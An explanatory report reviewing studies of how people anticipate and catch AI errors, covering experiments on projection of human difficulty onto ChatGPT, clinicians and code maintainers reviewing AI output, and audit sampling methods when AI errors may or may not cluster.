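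Participants' estimates fell less steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT than for people, which suggests that they only partly project human difficulty onto AI. But participants also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people, and difficulty should matter less for a very able test-taker. To account for this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers. These participants' estimates for humans fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because selecting the people who gave the highest estimates also tends to select those who gave high estimates at every level of difficulty.

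How a reviewer ranks pages by how likely they are to be wrong matters more than how sharply she expects errors to increase with difficulty. If she has time for 20 pages, she reads the 20 she thinks are most likely to be wrong. She will choose the same 20 whether she expects hard pages to go wrong three or five times as often as easy ones.

Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and then revised their estimate for another. As the ability model predicts, a success raised their estimates more if people found the problem hard, and a failure lowered them more if people found it easy. The problem's difficulty mattered much less after a failure than after a success. By the researchers' figures, a failure on one of the easiest problems lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

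### All or nothing

The ability model makes it hard to trust an AI system with one kind of work but not another. A manager who sees it beat her staff on hard problems will conclude that it has more ability and expect it to beat them on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, given two kinds of task, someone who projects fully always settles on giving AI both or neither, even when giving it only one would be best.

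They tested a milder version of this with 117 participants. People succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 practice problems to a person or the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then decided who would do a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems. The best choice was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

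Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed live. The other half worked with a "black box" that the researchers described in neutral terms. In the final round, 34% of the Morgan group gave all 20 problems to the AI, compared with 15% of the black box group. The best choice was also less common with Morgan (55% against 73%).

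Those shares amount to about 20 people against 9, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier round with 309 participants, fewer people also gave everything to the black box, but the share making the best choice did not increase. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later round. The mistake also made a fairly small difference, since giving Morgan everything would produce about 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

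More than half of the Morgan group found the best choice after only 60 tries, which is encouraging for Kahneman and Klein's second condition, the opportunity to learn. But the problems came in two labelled kinds, and participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. Reviewers of legal or financial work seldom have either advantage.

### Mistakes that no person would make

In their last experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people react to strange AI errors. The parenting website ParentData has a chatbot called Dewey, which responds to each question by picking from a set of answers that people have checked. When Dewey picks the wrong one, the user gets sound advice on a different question.

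The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. Half of the parents saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw odder ones that were equally useless. When the question was which brand of car seat to buy, the more reasonable wrong answer explained where in the car to install the seat, while the odder one discussed brands of baby food.

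The odder mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more. Parents then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the odder mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it.

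Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents overreacted, because users found most of Dewey's answers very useful. That is plausible, but they did not test whether chatbots that make odder mistakes also make more of them. Either way, a reviewer who reacts as the parents did may distrust a whole draft after one bizarre error. She would then check more of it, but she would not know from that error where to look. An error that looks like a colleague's slip may worry her much less, even if it is just as serious.

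### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw whether the model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate.

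For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, their reasons sometimes fitted the ability model. One person explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", a belief people would hold about a machine but not about a person. So people seem to have some separate ideas about what AI is good at.

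Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a better system can produce worse results. One system can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. A user who sees that the first system can do only arithmetic will give it only arithmetic problems, and it will get them all right. If she sees the second system solve multivariable calculus and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong.

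The researchers then compared eight real systems. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users relied on it whenever they were more than 50% confident in an answer. It came last if they required 99% confidence, which treats a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as a missed right one. This is weak evidence that people are overconfident in better systems, because the eight scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations came from a small language model that the researchers had trained on the judgments.

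Their appendix describes a small test that is more relevant to reviewers. Participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions, knowing that some came from people and some from AI but not which. They then predicted whether the same source would get another question right, and their predictions were more accurate for people. Because they did not know the source, they had to reason the same way about both, like a reviewer who does not know that a colleague has pasted in AI text. The human answers came from only 15 people, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

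### Expecting one general ability

People may even expect an AI system's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI systems whose scores roughly matched those of the human partners on each topic.

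Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

They also expected the AI's scores in the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When the less accurate AI partners did worse than expected in the first round, people lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. A reviewer who thinks this way might expect an AI tool that proved reliable on contract law to be reliable on tax as well.

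This experiment somewhat exaggerates the mistake. To match the human scores, Kelly and colleagues chose AI systems separately for each topic, so the "partner" could be a mixture of several systems. A single system's abilities might be more closely correlated across topics, as participants expected.

Kelly and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that people project their own difficulties onto AI. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected other people to have done badly too, but they hardly lowered their estimates for the AI.

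He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found strong projection in decisions that have no right answer. They asked 300 Americans to make choices about money, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or give to a stranger. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the choice OpenAI's GPT-4o made. Each participant's predictions also tended to follow their own choices.

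In a follow-up, 300 other participants predicted what people would choose and projected their own choices to about the same extent. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better. People may think AI is cleverer than they are but expect it to share their tastes. This would matter when a reviewer checks judgment calls. For example, an auditor reading an AI system's estimate of how many customers will not pay may assume the system was as cautious as she would have been.

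### Online workers and expert reviewers

Nearly all of these participants were online workers, and even the parents in the Dewey experiment were not experts in judging AI. Kelly and colleagues say that researchers should next study experts who regularly work with AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which radiologists gave the wrong weight to good AI predictions, but projection may not be the cause.

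Experts could project human difficulty onto AI less than online workers do, because they see more AI output in their own field and can recognise more of its mistakes. He and colleagues found no benefit from experience in their experiment, which is a reason for doubt, but their participants used AI only about two days a week and may rarely have learned when it was wrong. Experts could also project more, because they know in much more detail what people find difficult and have more reason to be confident in that knowledge. An online worker has a rough idea that fractions are harder than addition, while an auditor may have twenty years of evidence that competent bookkeepers get bank reconciliations right.

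The AI systems in these experiments are also several years old. Their age matters less for how people reason than for how much that reasoning misleads them. Dreyfuss and Raux do not insist that projection is an error, since human performance is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows little about an AI system. Projection misleads people more when the system's difficulties differ more from their own. In van Noord and Voors's Dutch puzzles, a reviewer who projected human difficulty onto GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked for its errors in the right place.

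All four studies also concern what people expect AI to know, find difficult or prefer. None tested whether people judge AI work by the other cues that reviewers use on human work, such as untidy layout, hesitant wording or signs of haste. A reviewer could drop one habit and keep another. For example, one who reads that AI systems damage files during simple copying might start checking the simple parts of a document but still read less carefully when a page looks tidy.

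## How often professionals catch AI errors

Unlike the participants in those experiments, professional reviewers have the finished work in front of them and must find the errors in it. In recent studies, doctors and programmers caught anywhere from about a third of an AI system's errors to nearly all of them. A low catch rate does not by itself show that the cues they use to spot human errors fail on AI errors, since reviewers miss many human errors too.

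### The study that would settle the question

Suppose 40 auditors each review some accounts prepared by bookkeepers and some prepared by an AI system. The bookkeepers and the system made their errors while doing the work, at the same rate, and the researchers know where every error is. The auditors know whether a bookkeeper or the system prepared the accounts for only half of them. The researchers record which errors each auditor catches, how often she objects to a correct entry, and which pages she reads closely.

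Each of these features guards against a wrong conclusion. If different auditors reviewed the two kinds of accounts, one group might be better at finding errors. If the researchers counted only catches, an auditor who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The human and AI errors also have to match in kind, seriousness, and how easily someone could confirm them after looking at the right line. Their surroundings should differ, because that is where the old cues are supposed to fail. A researcher who picked only AI errors on untidy pages would remove the difference she wanted to measure.

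The results might look like these invented figures.

| | Human errors caught | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor does not know the author | 60% | 45% |
| Auditor knows the author | 60% | 35% |

The 15-point gap in the first row would have to come from the work itself, because auditors who don't know the author can't be deferring to a machine. The further 10 points in the second row would suggest that auditors trust the AI system too much. The researchers would still need the reading records to show that the old cues misled the auditors. Misled auditors would have skimmed the pages that contained the AI errors, so if the records show close reading of those pages, the auditors accepted the errors for some other reason.

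A study comparing how often auditors catch bookkeepers' errors and AI errors would be expensive. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 45% one takes about 170 errors of each kind if one auditor checks each error. If one entry in 20 is wrong, the study would need 3,400 entries from bookkeepers and 3,400 from AI, and someone would have to establish the correct version of each.

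Researchers often avoid this work by planting errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. His first set was too basic and the models found them easily, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. The best tool then caught 71. The catch rate for planted errors therefore depends heavily on who plants them, and Litvak warns that his may not resemble the errors in real papers.

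Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote a text is also difficult, because some people can recognise AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that five experienced users could identify AI articles very accurately. But 63 university lecturers did little better than guessing in a study covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognise AI work. They recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Researchers would have to ask each reviewer to guess the author, then check whether the good guessers gave different results.

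Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a more modest test for hospitals. Clinicians and an AI model each diagnose the same set of the hospital's own cases, and evaluators sort the results into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. The researchers know of no published breakdown of this kind for a hospital's own cases.

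In their hypothetical example, the model gets 75 of 1,000 cases wrong, and clinicians working alone get 15 of those 75 wrong too. A clinician who forms her own opinion first therefore has the knowledge to catch 60 of the 75 errors, or 80%. That is somewhat worse than her accuracy across all cases, which is 90.5%. Testing for shared errors also takes many cases. If a hospital rejected any model that shared more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as chance would produce, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

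### Doctors who see wrong answers

A recent experiment with dermatologists comes fairly close to this design, because the AI system's errors occurred naturally and the doctors answered first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each received 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own.

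The published figures are detailed enough to work out the four groups Amoei and colleagues describe, but only for exam-style questions, not for hospital patients.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (99%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

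CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians still reached the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. In 44 of the 61 failures, the physician had also answered the question wrong on her own, so she lacked the knowledge to correct CORA. In the other 17, she changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The physicians working alone were right on 52% of the questions that CORA got wrong, compared with 73% of those it got right. Both were wrong about 1.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In the Dutch word puzzles, the AI also made more errors on items that people found hard. This pattern makes AI errors easier to locate, since a doctor can check difficult questions more carefully, but harder to correct.

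Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer. When physicians' first answers were right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their answers in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The researchers call this a safety risk. They did not vary the citations at random, so some physicians may have seen support in a source because they already doubted their own answer.

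A missing supporting citation was a good cue, though. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, most of the raters found no supporting citation for 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers and 25 of its 168 right ones. Answers without a supporting citation were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 7% for answers that had one. Missing support was about 3.6 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and this likelihood ratio makes it a better cue than any that Eyolfson's or Butler's team measured in human code.

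The physicians also had good reason to defer to CORA. In the 144 decisions where only one of the two was right and the physician saw a supporting citation, CORA was right 121 times. If the physicians had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have scored 87.5%, higher than the 82.6% they achieved by using their judgment. Many of their misses resulted from a sensible policy of deferring. Someone whose job is to catch the system's errors cannot adopt that policy, but the result shows that a reviewer with valid cues can still have a low catch rate.

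Two trials with physicians in Pakistan used planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first, a 2025 trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got sound advice on every case, and the other half got advice with a serious error in three of the six.

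The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list 90.5% of the time, and the second group 76.1%. If the bad advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, the second group got about 62% of those right. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. It also had no group that received the same wrong advice from a colleague, so it cannot show whether physicians accept errors more readily from ChatGPT than from a colleague.

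In the second trial, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The researchers derived the case ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. So physicians who had no reliable sign of when to doubt the advice could use one when they got it. Because the group saw both kinds of information, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the warnings about particular cases.

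### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Doctors also correct machine-written text. *For the record*, a review of clinical note-writing software, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% (presumably the share of notes with at least one). This is one of the highest catch rates for any profession, but doctors who dictated a note already know what it should say. The same review warns that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong.

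Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients are less informative about how often professionals catch errors. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The software produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the low figure is weak evidence of how often staff noticed an error. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer correcting the drafts than they would spend writing a reply. This suggests that they find a lot to correct, but it doesn't show what proportion of the errors they catch.

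### Programmers who review AI code

The best result for expert reviewers comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three widely used Python projects. Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. The four reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and 47 by people, without knowing who had written which.

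The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI changes, covering 27 different problems, that METR knew had failed the project's automated tests. They would have accepted a failing change for only one of the 27 problems. METR's standard instructions told maintainers that the changes had passed the tests, so if these 31 came with the same instructions, the maintainers reviewed them after being falsely told they had passed. With so few cases, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as about 80%.

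The maintainers also raised many false alarms. They rejected 32% of the human changes, all of which the projects had previously accepted. They objected to about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for this strictness. Some objections were about style, and others were that the change did not solve the problem or broke something else. A maintainer might therefore have rejected a failing change for its style without noticing the fault.

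The errors in METR's experiment occurred naturally, and the same maintainers reviewed AI and human code without being told who wrote it. But the projects had accepted all the human code, so the experiment included no human changes that were wrong. It therefore shows that maintainers reject broken AI code, but not whether they reject it more or less often than broken human code.

Human reviewers did much worse in an older experiment at OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by ChatGPT, in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT.

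The result is hard to apply because people had inserted the bugs into AI code and tried to choose ones that an AI reviewer would miss at least one time in three. OpenAI also had a set of natural ChatGPT bugs, but a person had already found each of them, so they were easier to catch than average. Neither set gives the rate at which people catch the errors a model makes on its own. But CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in answers that people had rated "flawless" for ChatGPT's training, so reviewers were missing some natural errors.

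McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They do not mention reviewers looking in the wrong place, although a reviewer who writes only a few comments may have looked in only a few places.

Records from real projects are much larger but harder to interpret. In software, others can review a proposed change before it becomes part of the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI code than human code. Reviewers may have caught a larger share of the errors in the AI code, or the AI code may have contained more errors.

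Whether a project accepts a pull request is also a poor guide to whether anyone found an error. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that the agent had clearly failed in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from AI agents. For *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents. They found that acceptance did not reliably reflect quality and that some of the fixes had introduced new, severe bugs.

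In many cases, no person reviewed the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared human and AI pull requests within the same projects. Among those that received any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI pull requests and 25% of the human ones, while automated reviewers alone handled 58% of the AI pull requests and 53% of the human ones. These records understate human review, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. Even so, an error that gets through a project like this is often not evidence about experts' instincts.

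### Other reasons for missing an error

Reviewers might miss AI errors for at least four reasons unrelated to misleading cues. Each would lead to a different result in the ideal study.

| Explanation | More misses on AI work, author hidden? | More misses on AI work, author known? | What else the study would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cues no longer fit | Yes | Yes | Reviewers skimmed the pages with the missed errors |
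| Time pressure | No | No | Misses fall when reviewers have more time |
| Deference to machines | No | Yes | Reviewers accept errors on pages they read closely |
| Rare errors | No, if both authors err equally often | No, if both authors err equally often | Misses rise as errors become rarer |
| Someone else wrote the work | No | No | Misses fall when reviewers check their own work |

Professionals can face time pressure when they review AI's work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and a larger share of approvals came without a comment. Developers reversed or repaired accepted changes at about the same rate as before, which may mean that quality held up. But the data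 end ten months after the order, and the average bug in Linux took 1.4 years to fix, so some errors may not have surfaced yet.

Deference may explain part of the result in the Pakistani trials, where physicians who had learned about AI's weaknesses still did worse with bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Like these trials, the 2023 experiment in which AI made management consultants' work worse on one task did not include equally wrong advice from a person.

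There is also evidence that reviewers spend longer on code when they believe a machine wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. When the code was complex, participants looked at those passages for up to 60% longer. Their eye movements across the code did not change, which the researchers take to mean that they were no more thorough. Most participants said they judged both kinds of code by the same criteria, while 12 said they changed their criteria, for instance by paying more attention to the logic. The study did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

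Errors by good AI systems and careful colleagues can be hard to catch because they are rare. In the Pakistani trials, half of the cases contained an error, so an alert physician would soon have learned to be suspicious. CORA was wrong about one time in eight. If a system is wrong once in 200 items, its reviewer can work for days without finding an error and may start to read less carefully. She would then miss errors because the system is so reliable, and would probably miss just as many by an equally reliable colleague.

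A reviewer who did not write the work has to reconstruct what the author, human or AI, was trying to do. The dictated notes show how much easier review is for someone who already knows the right content. Fourteen of the programmers that Khojah and colleagues studied partly made up for lacking that knowledge by using the prompt, which the researchers displayed with the labelled code. They treated it either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of the code.

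### Finding the error and recognising it

Nearly all of the controlled studies test whether reviewers recognise an error in front of them, not whether their error cues help them find the page it is on. The dermatologists saw one question at a time, and the physicians in Pakistan saw six cases. The human-written changes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines, so a maintainer could read every line of a typical one.

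Short items are practical for researchers because an exam key or automated test can establish the right answer, whereas finding every natural error in a 200-page report is as hard as reviewing it. As a result, these studies show that professionals often miss AI errors, but none shows that misleading cues are the reason, and most could not have shown it.

Their good results have the same limitation. When maintainers reject almost all of an agent's broken code, or a doctor corrects nearly every serious mistake in a note, their knowledge of the subject clearly still helps them catch a machine's errors. That knowledge probably explains some of the difference between METR's maintainers, who knew their projects well, and OpenAI's contractors, who sometimes did not know the library they were reviewing. The two groups faced very different bugs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Research cited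 by He and colleagues also found that experienced developers were better than others at checking AI code.

Scientists also seem able to judge AI work in their own fields. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent about nine and a half minutes on each criticism. They found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's best human reviewer, and they described weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share, such as losing track of content across long files. The study had only the scientists' own judgments of which criticisms were correct, so it cannot show which errors they missed.

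If a maintainer catches 96% of the broken changes she reads but has time to read only a fifth of all changes, the share of all broken changes she catches depends on how well her cues help her choose which changes to read. If the cues are worthless for AI code, she will catch about 19% of the broken changes. If they lead her to a fifth that contains half of the broken changes, she will catch 48%. METR's experiment would have had the same result in both cases, because the maintainers read every change they received.

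## Audit sampling when errors may not cluster

A maintainer who has time to read only a fifth of the changes has to choose which ones. Auditors face the same choice with a client's invoices, and they have written standards for making it. Some of their methods rely on errors clustering, for instance in one clerk's work or one month's entries. An auditor who finds a mistake looks for similar ones nearby, and she moves on from a batch that seems clean. Schneier and Sanders claim that AI errors don't cluster. If they are right, neither habit helps with AI errors, but random sampling still works.

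### Random and directed samples

Auditors sample because testing everything is rarely practical, according to *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its sampling rules are in *AS 2315*.

Under those rules, auditors first consider in their plans any errors they expect in certain accounts, and they check every item that is too important to leave to chance. The items they pick because they expect errors there are a directed sample. The PCAOB considers sampling especially useful for accounts about which auditors have no special knowledge. The sample must then represent the whole account, so every item needs a chance of selection. The safest way to get such a sample is to choose items using random numbers.

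A directed sample is better for finding errors if the auditor's cues are valid, but only a random sample can be used to estimate the total number of errors. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds that they overstate the balance by $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. If she had picked the 50 items that looked worst, multiplying by 20 would give a figure that is far too high.

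Auditors may also choose items by hand without following any system, which they call haphazard selection. They are supposed to avoid conscious bias, such as always skipping items that are hard to locate. But an experienced reviewer may be drawn to untidy entries without noticing, so her sample depends partly on cues that may not indicate errors in AI work.

The number of random items she needs follows from a short calculation. If a share p of the items are wrong, each random item has a 1 − p chance of being correct, and n items in a row have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all being correct. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives:

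> n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

An auditor who finds no errors in 59 random items can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the items in the batch are wrong, because a batch with an error rate of 5% or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean items. The size of the batch hardly matters unless the batch is small. For a batch of 1,000, 258 clean items would be enough to support a rate below 1%.

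In a similar PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate a 5% error rate and tests 60 items. If she finds no errors, she may accept the result, but two or more may be too many. Two errors in 60 is only 3.3%, which is below her limit, but if the true rate were 5%, she would still find two or fewer errors about 42% of the time.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she reads. The PCAOB calls the possibility of missing one "nonsampling risk" and warns that an auditor can check every item and still miss a misstatement. The dermatologists who saw CORA's wrong answers ended up with the right answer only about a third of the time. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors would need 179 apparently clean items, instead of 59, to support the same claim about a 5% error rate.

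A random sample of 59 invoices is as informative about an AI system's work as about a bookkeeper's, even if their errors occur in different places, provided the reviewer is equally good at recognising both kinds of error.

### Looking for more errors near the first

Auditors must investigate the cause of each error they find in a sample, under both the international standard, ISA 530, and its Australian version, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021). If many errors share a feature, such as the type of transaction, location, product line or period, the auditor may then check every item with that feature.

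Factories that buy parts do something similar, called acceptance sampling. An inspector tests a few parts from each delivery and accepts or rejects the whole delivery based on the result. Many factories add switching rules, so that inspectors test more parts after rejected deliveries and fewer after a run of good ones. This makes sense if a supplier has good and bad periods. If faults instead occur independently at a constant rate, the delivery after a rejected one is no more likely to be bad than any other.

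A worked example shows how much clustering matters. Suppose 1,000 invoices are split into 20 batches of 50, and 20 invoices are wrong. A reviewer checks five random invoices from each batch and reads the rest of any batch where she finds an error.

In the first case, each batch is the work of one clerk, and two careless clerks made ten errors each. A sample of five from a careless clerk's batch has a 69% chance of including an error. In the second case, an AI system processed all the invoices, and its 20 errors were spread at random among them. The table gives averages over many such reviews.

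| | Two clerks made 10 errors each | 20 errors scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Batches read in full | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Invoices read | 162 | 187 |
| Errors found | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| Errors found per 100 invoices read | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Chance that an unread invoice is wrong, if its batch's sample was clean | 0.7% | 2.0% |

When the errors come from careless clerks, she finds about 14 of the 20 while reading less than a sixth of the invoices. When the errors are scattered, she reads more invoices and finds fewer than four errors. She would have found just as many by reading 187 invoices at random, so following up each error neither helps nor hurts.

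A clean sample also gives the reviewer no reassurance when errors are scattered. With the clerks, a clean sample of five cuts the chance of an error in the rest of the batch from 2% to 0.7%, but with scattered errors the chance stays at 2%.

The two columns have the same true error rate, but an office's review records would show 8.5 errors per 100 invoices checked for the clerks and 2.0 for the AI system. The office might conclude that the AI system was four times as accurate. The difference arises because the reviewer directs the extra reading to where more errors are expected, which raises the error rate found for the clerks but not for the AI system. To compare the two fairly, the office should count only the errors in the first five invoices from each batch.

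The example exaggerates how much people's errors cluster by having two clerks make all the mistakes. In the Linux records, junior developers wrote buggy commits only somewhat more often than senior ones. Auditors find most misstatements in a small number of accounts, which suggests stronger clustering, although this may partly reflect where they look. With real clerks, following up would probably find more than four errors and fewer than 14.

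### Clustering and the estimate

The reviewer's first 100 invoices, five from each batch, give a fair estimate of the number of wrong invoices in both cases. On average, two of the 100 are wrong, and multiplying by ten gives the true total of 20. The estimate is about equally precise in both cases because she sampled every batch.

Clustering does hurt an auditor who saves time by reading a few whole batches. Statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, the factor by which sampling in groups increases the variance of an estimate:

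> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of items she reads in each batch she picks, and r is the within-batch correlation. The correlation is 0 if items in the same batch are no more alike than items from different batches, and 1 if every batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

For the two careless clerks, r is about 0.17. If the auditor picks two batches at random and reads all 50 invoices in each, the design effect is about 9, so her 100 invoices give her about as much information as 11 picked individually. She has an 81% chance of seeing no errors, because 18 of the 20 batches are clean. If she picked ten batches and read ten invoices in each, the design effect would fall to 2.5, and her 100 invoices would be as informative as about 40 picked individually.

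When errors are scattered at random, r is about 0, so the design effect is 1 and two whole batches are as good as any other 100 invoices. Her chance of seeing no errors would be 12%. The AUASB advises against sampling blocks of neighbouring items because, in most sets of records, items in a sequence tend to resemble each other. If Schneier and Sanders were right, AI work would be an exception, and auditors could estimate its error rate by reading whichever pages were easiest to reach.

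### Whether AI errors cluster

Schneier and Sanders write that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They give no measurements, and the evidence from other sources is mostly against their claim. However, AI errors may cluster around different things than human errors do.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*. They gave AI systems the same information in four file formats: plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (a structured format that programs use to exchange data) and CSV (a table with commas between the values). They tested document tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 250 items from each of four tasks, including medical exam questions and predictions of credit card default. They ran each combination three times, for a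 total of 48,000 runs.

In one case, the OpenAI tool, which used GPT-4o, had to decide which of two patients should receive care first. It correctly found no medical reason to prefer either patient when the record was a text file, but when the same record was a CSV file, it chose Patient A and cited details about the patients' jobs.

Similar failures occurred on a set of health-related records that the researchers had assembled, where the four tools were right 93% of the time on average with plain text and 68% with CSV. Among cases that a tool got right in some formats and wrong in others, CSV had the highest error rate, up to 92% for one tool.

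The format of the input could be an excellent cue for a reviewer. On the health records, the OpenAI tool was right 98.7% of the time with Markdown and 69.9% with CSV. Suppose it processes 900 Markdown records and 100 CSV records at those rates. It will make about 42 errors, 30 of them in CSV records. A reviewer who reads only the 100 CSV records will find those 30 errors, while one who reads 100 records at random will find about four. The likelihood ratio for CSV is about 10, much higher than for late-night commits or careless names in human code.

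But the cue differed between tools. On the medical exam questions, CSV lowered the OpenAI tool's accuracy by 52 points and the Anthropic tool's by 25, but hardly affected the Google tool's. The Alibaba tool did slightly better with CSV than with plain text, and 17 points worse with JSON. A reviewer who learned from the OpenAI tool to distrust CSV would have checked the wrong answers from the Alibaba tool.

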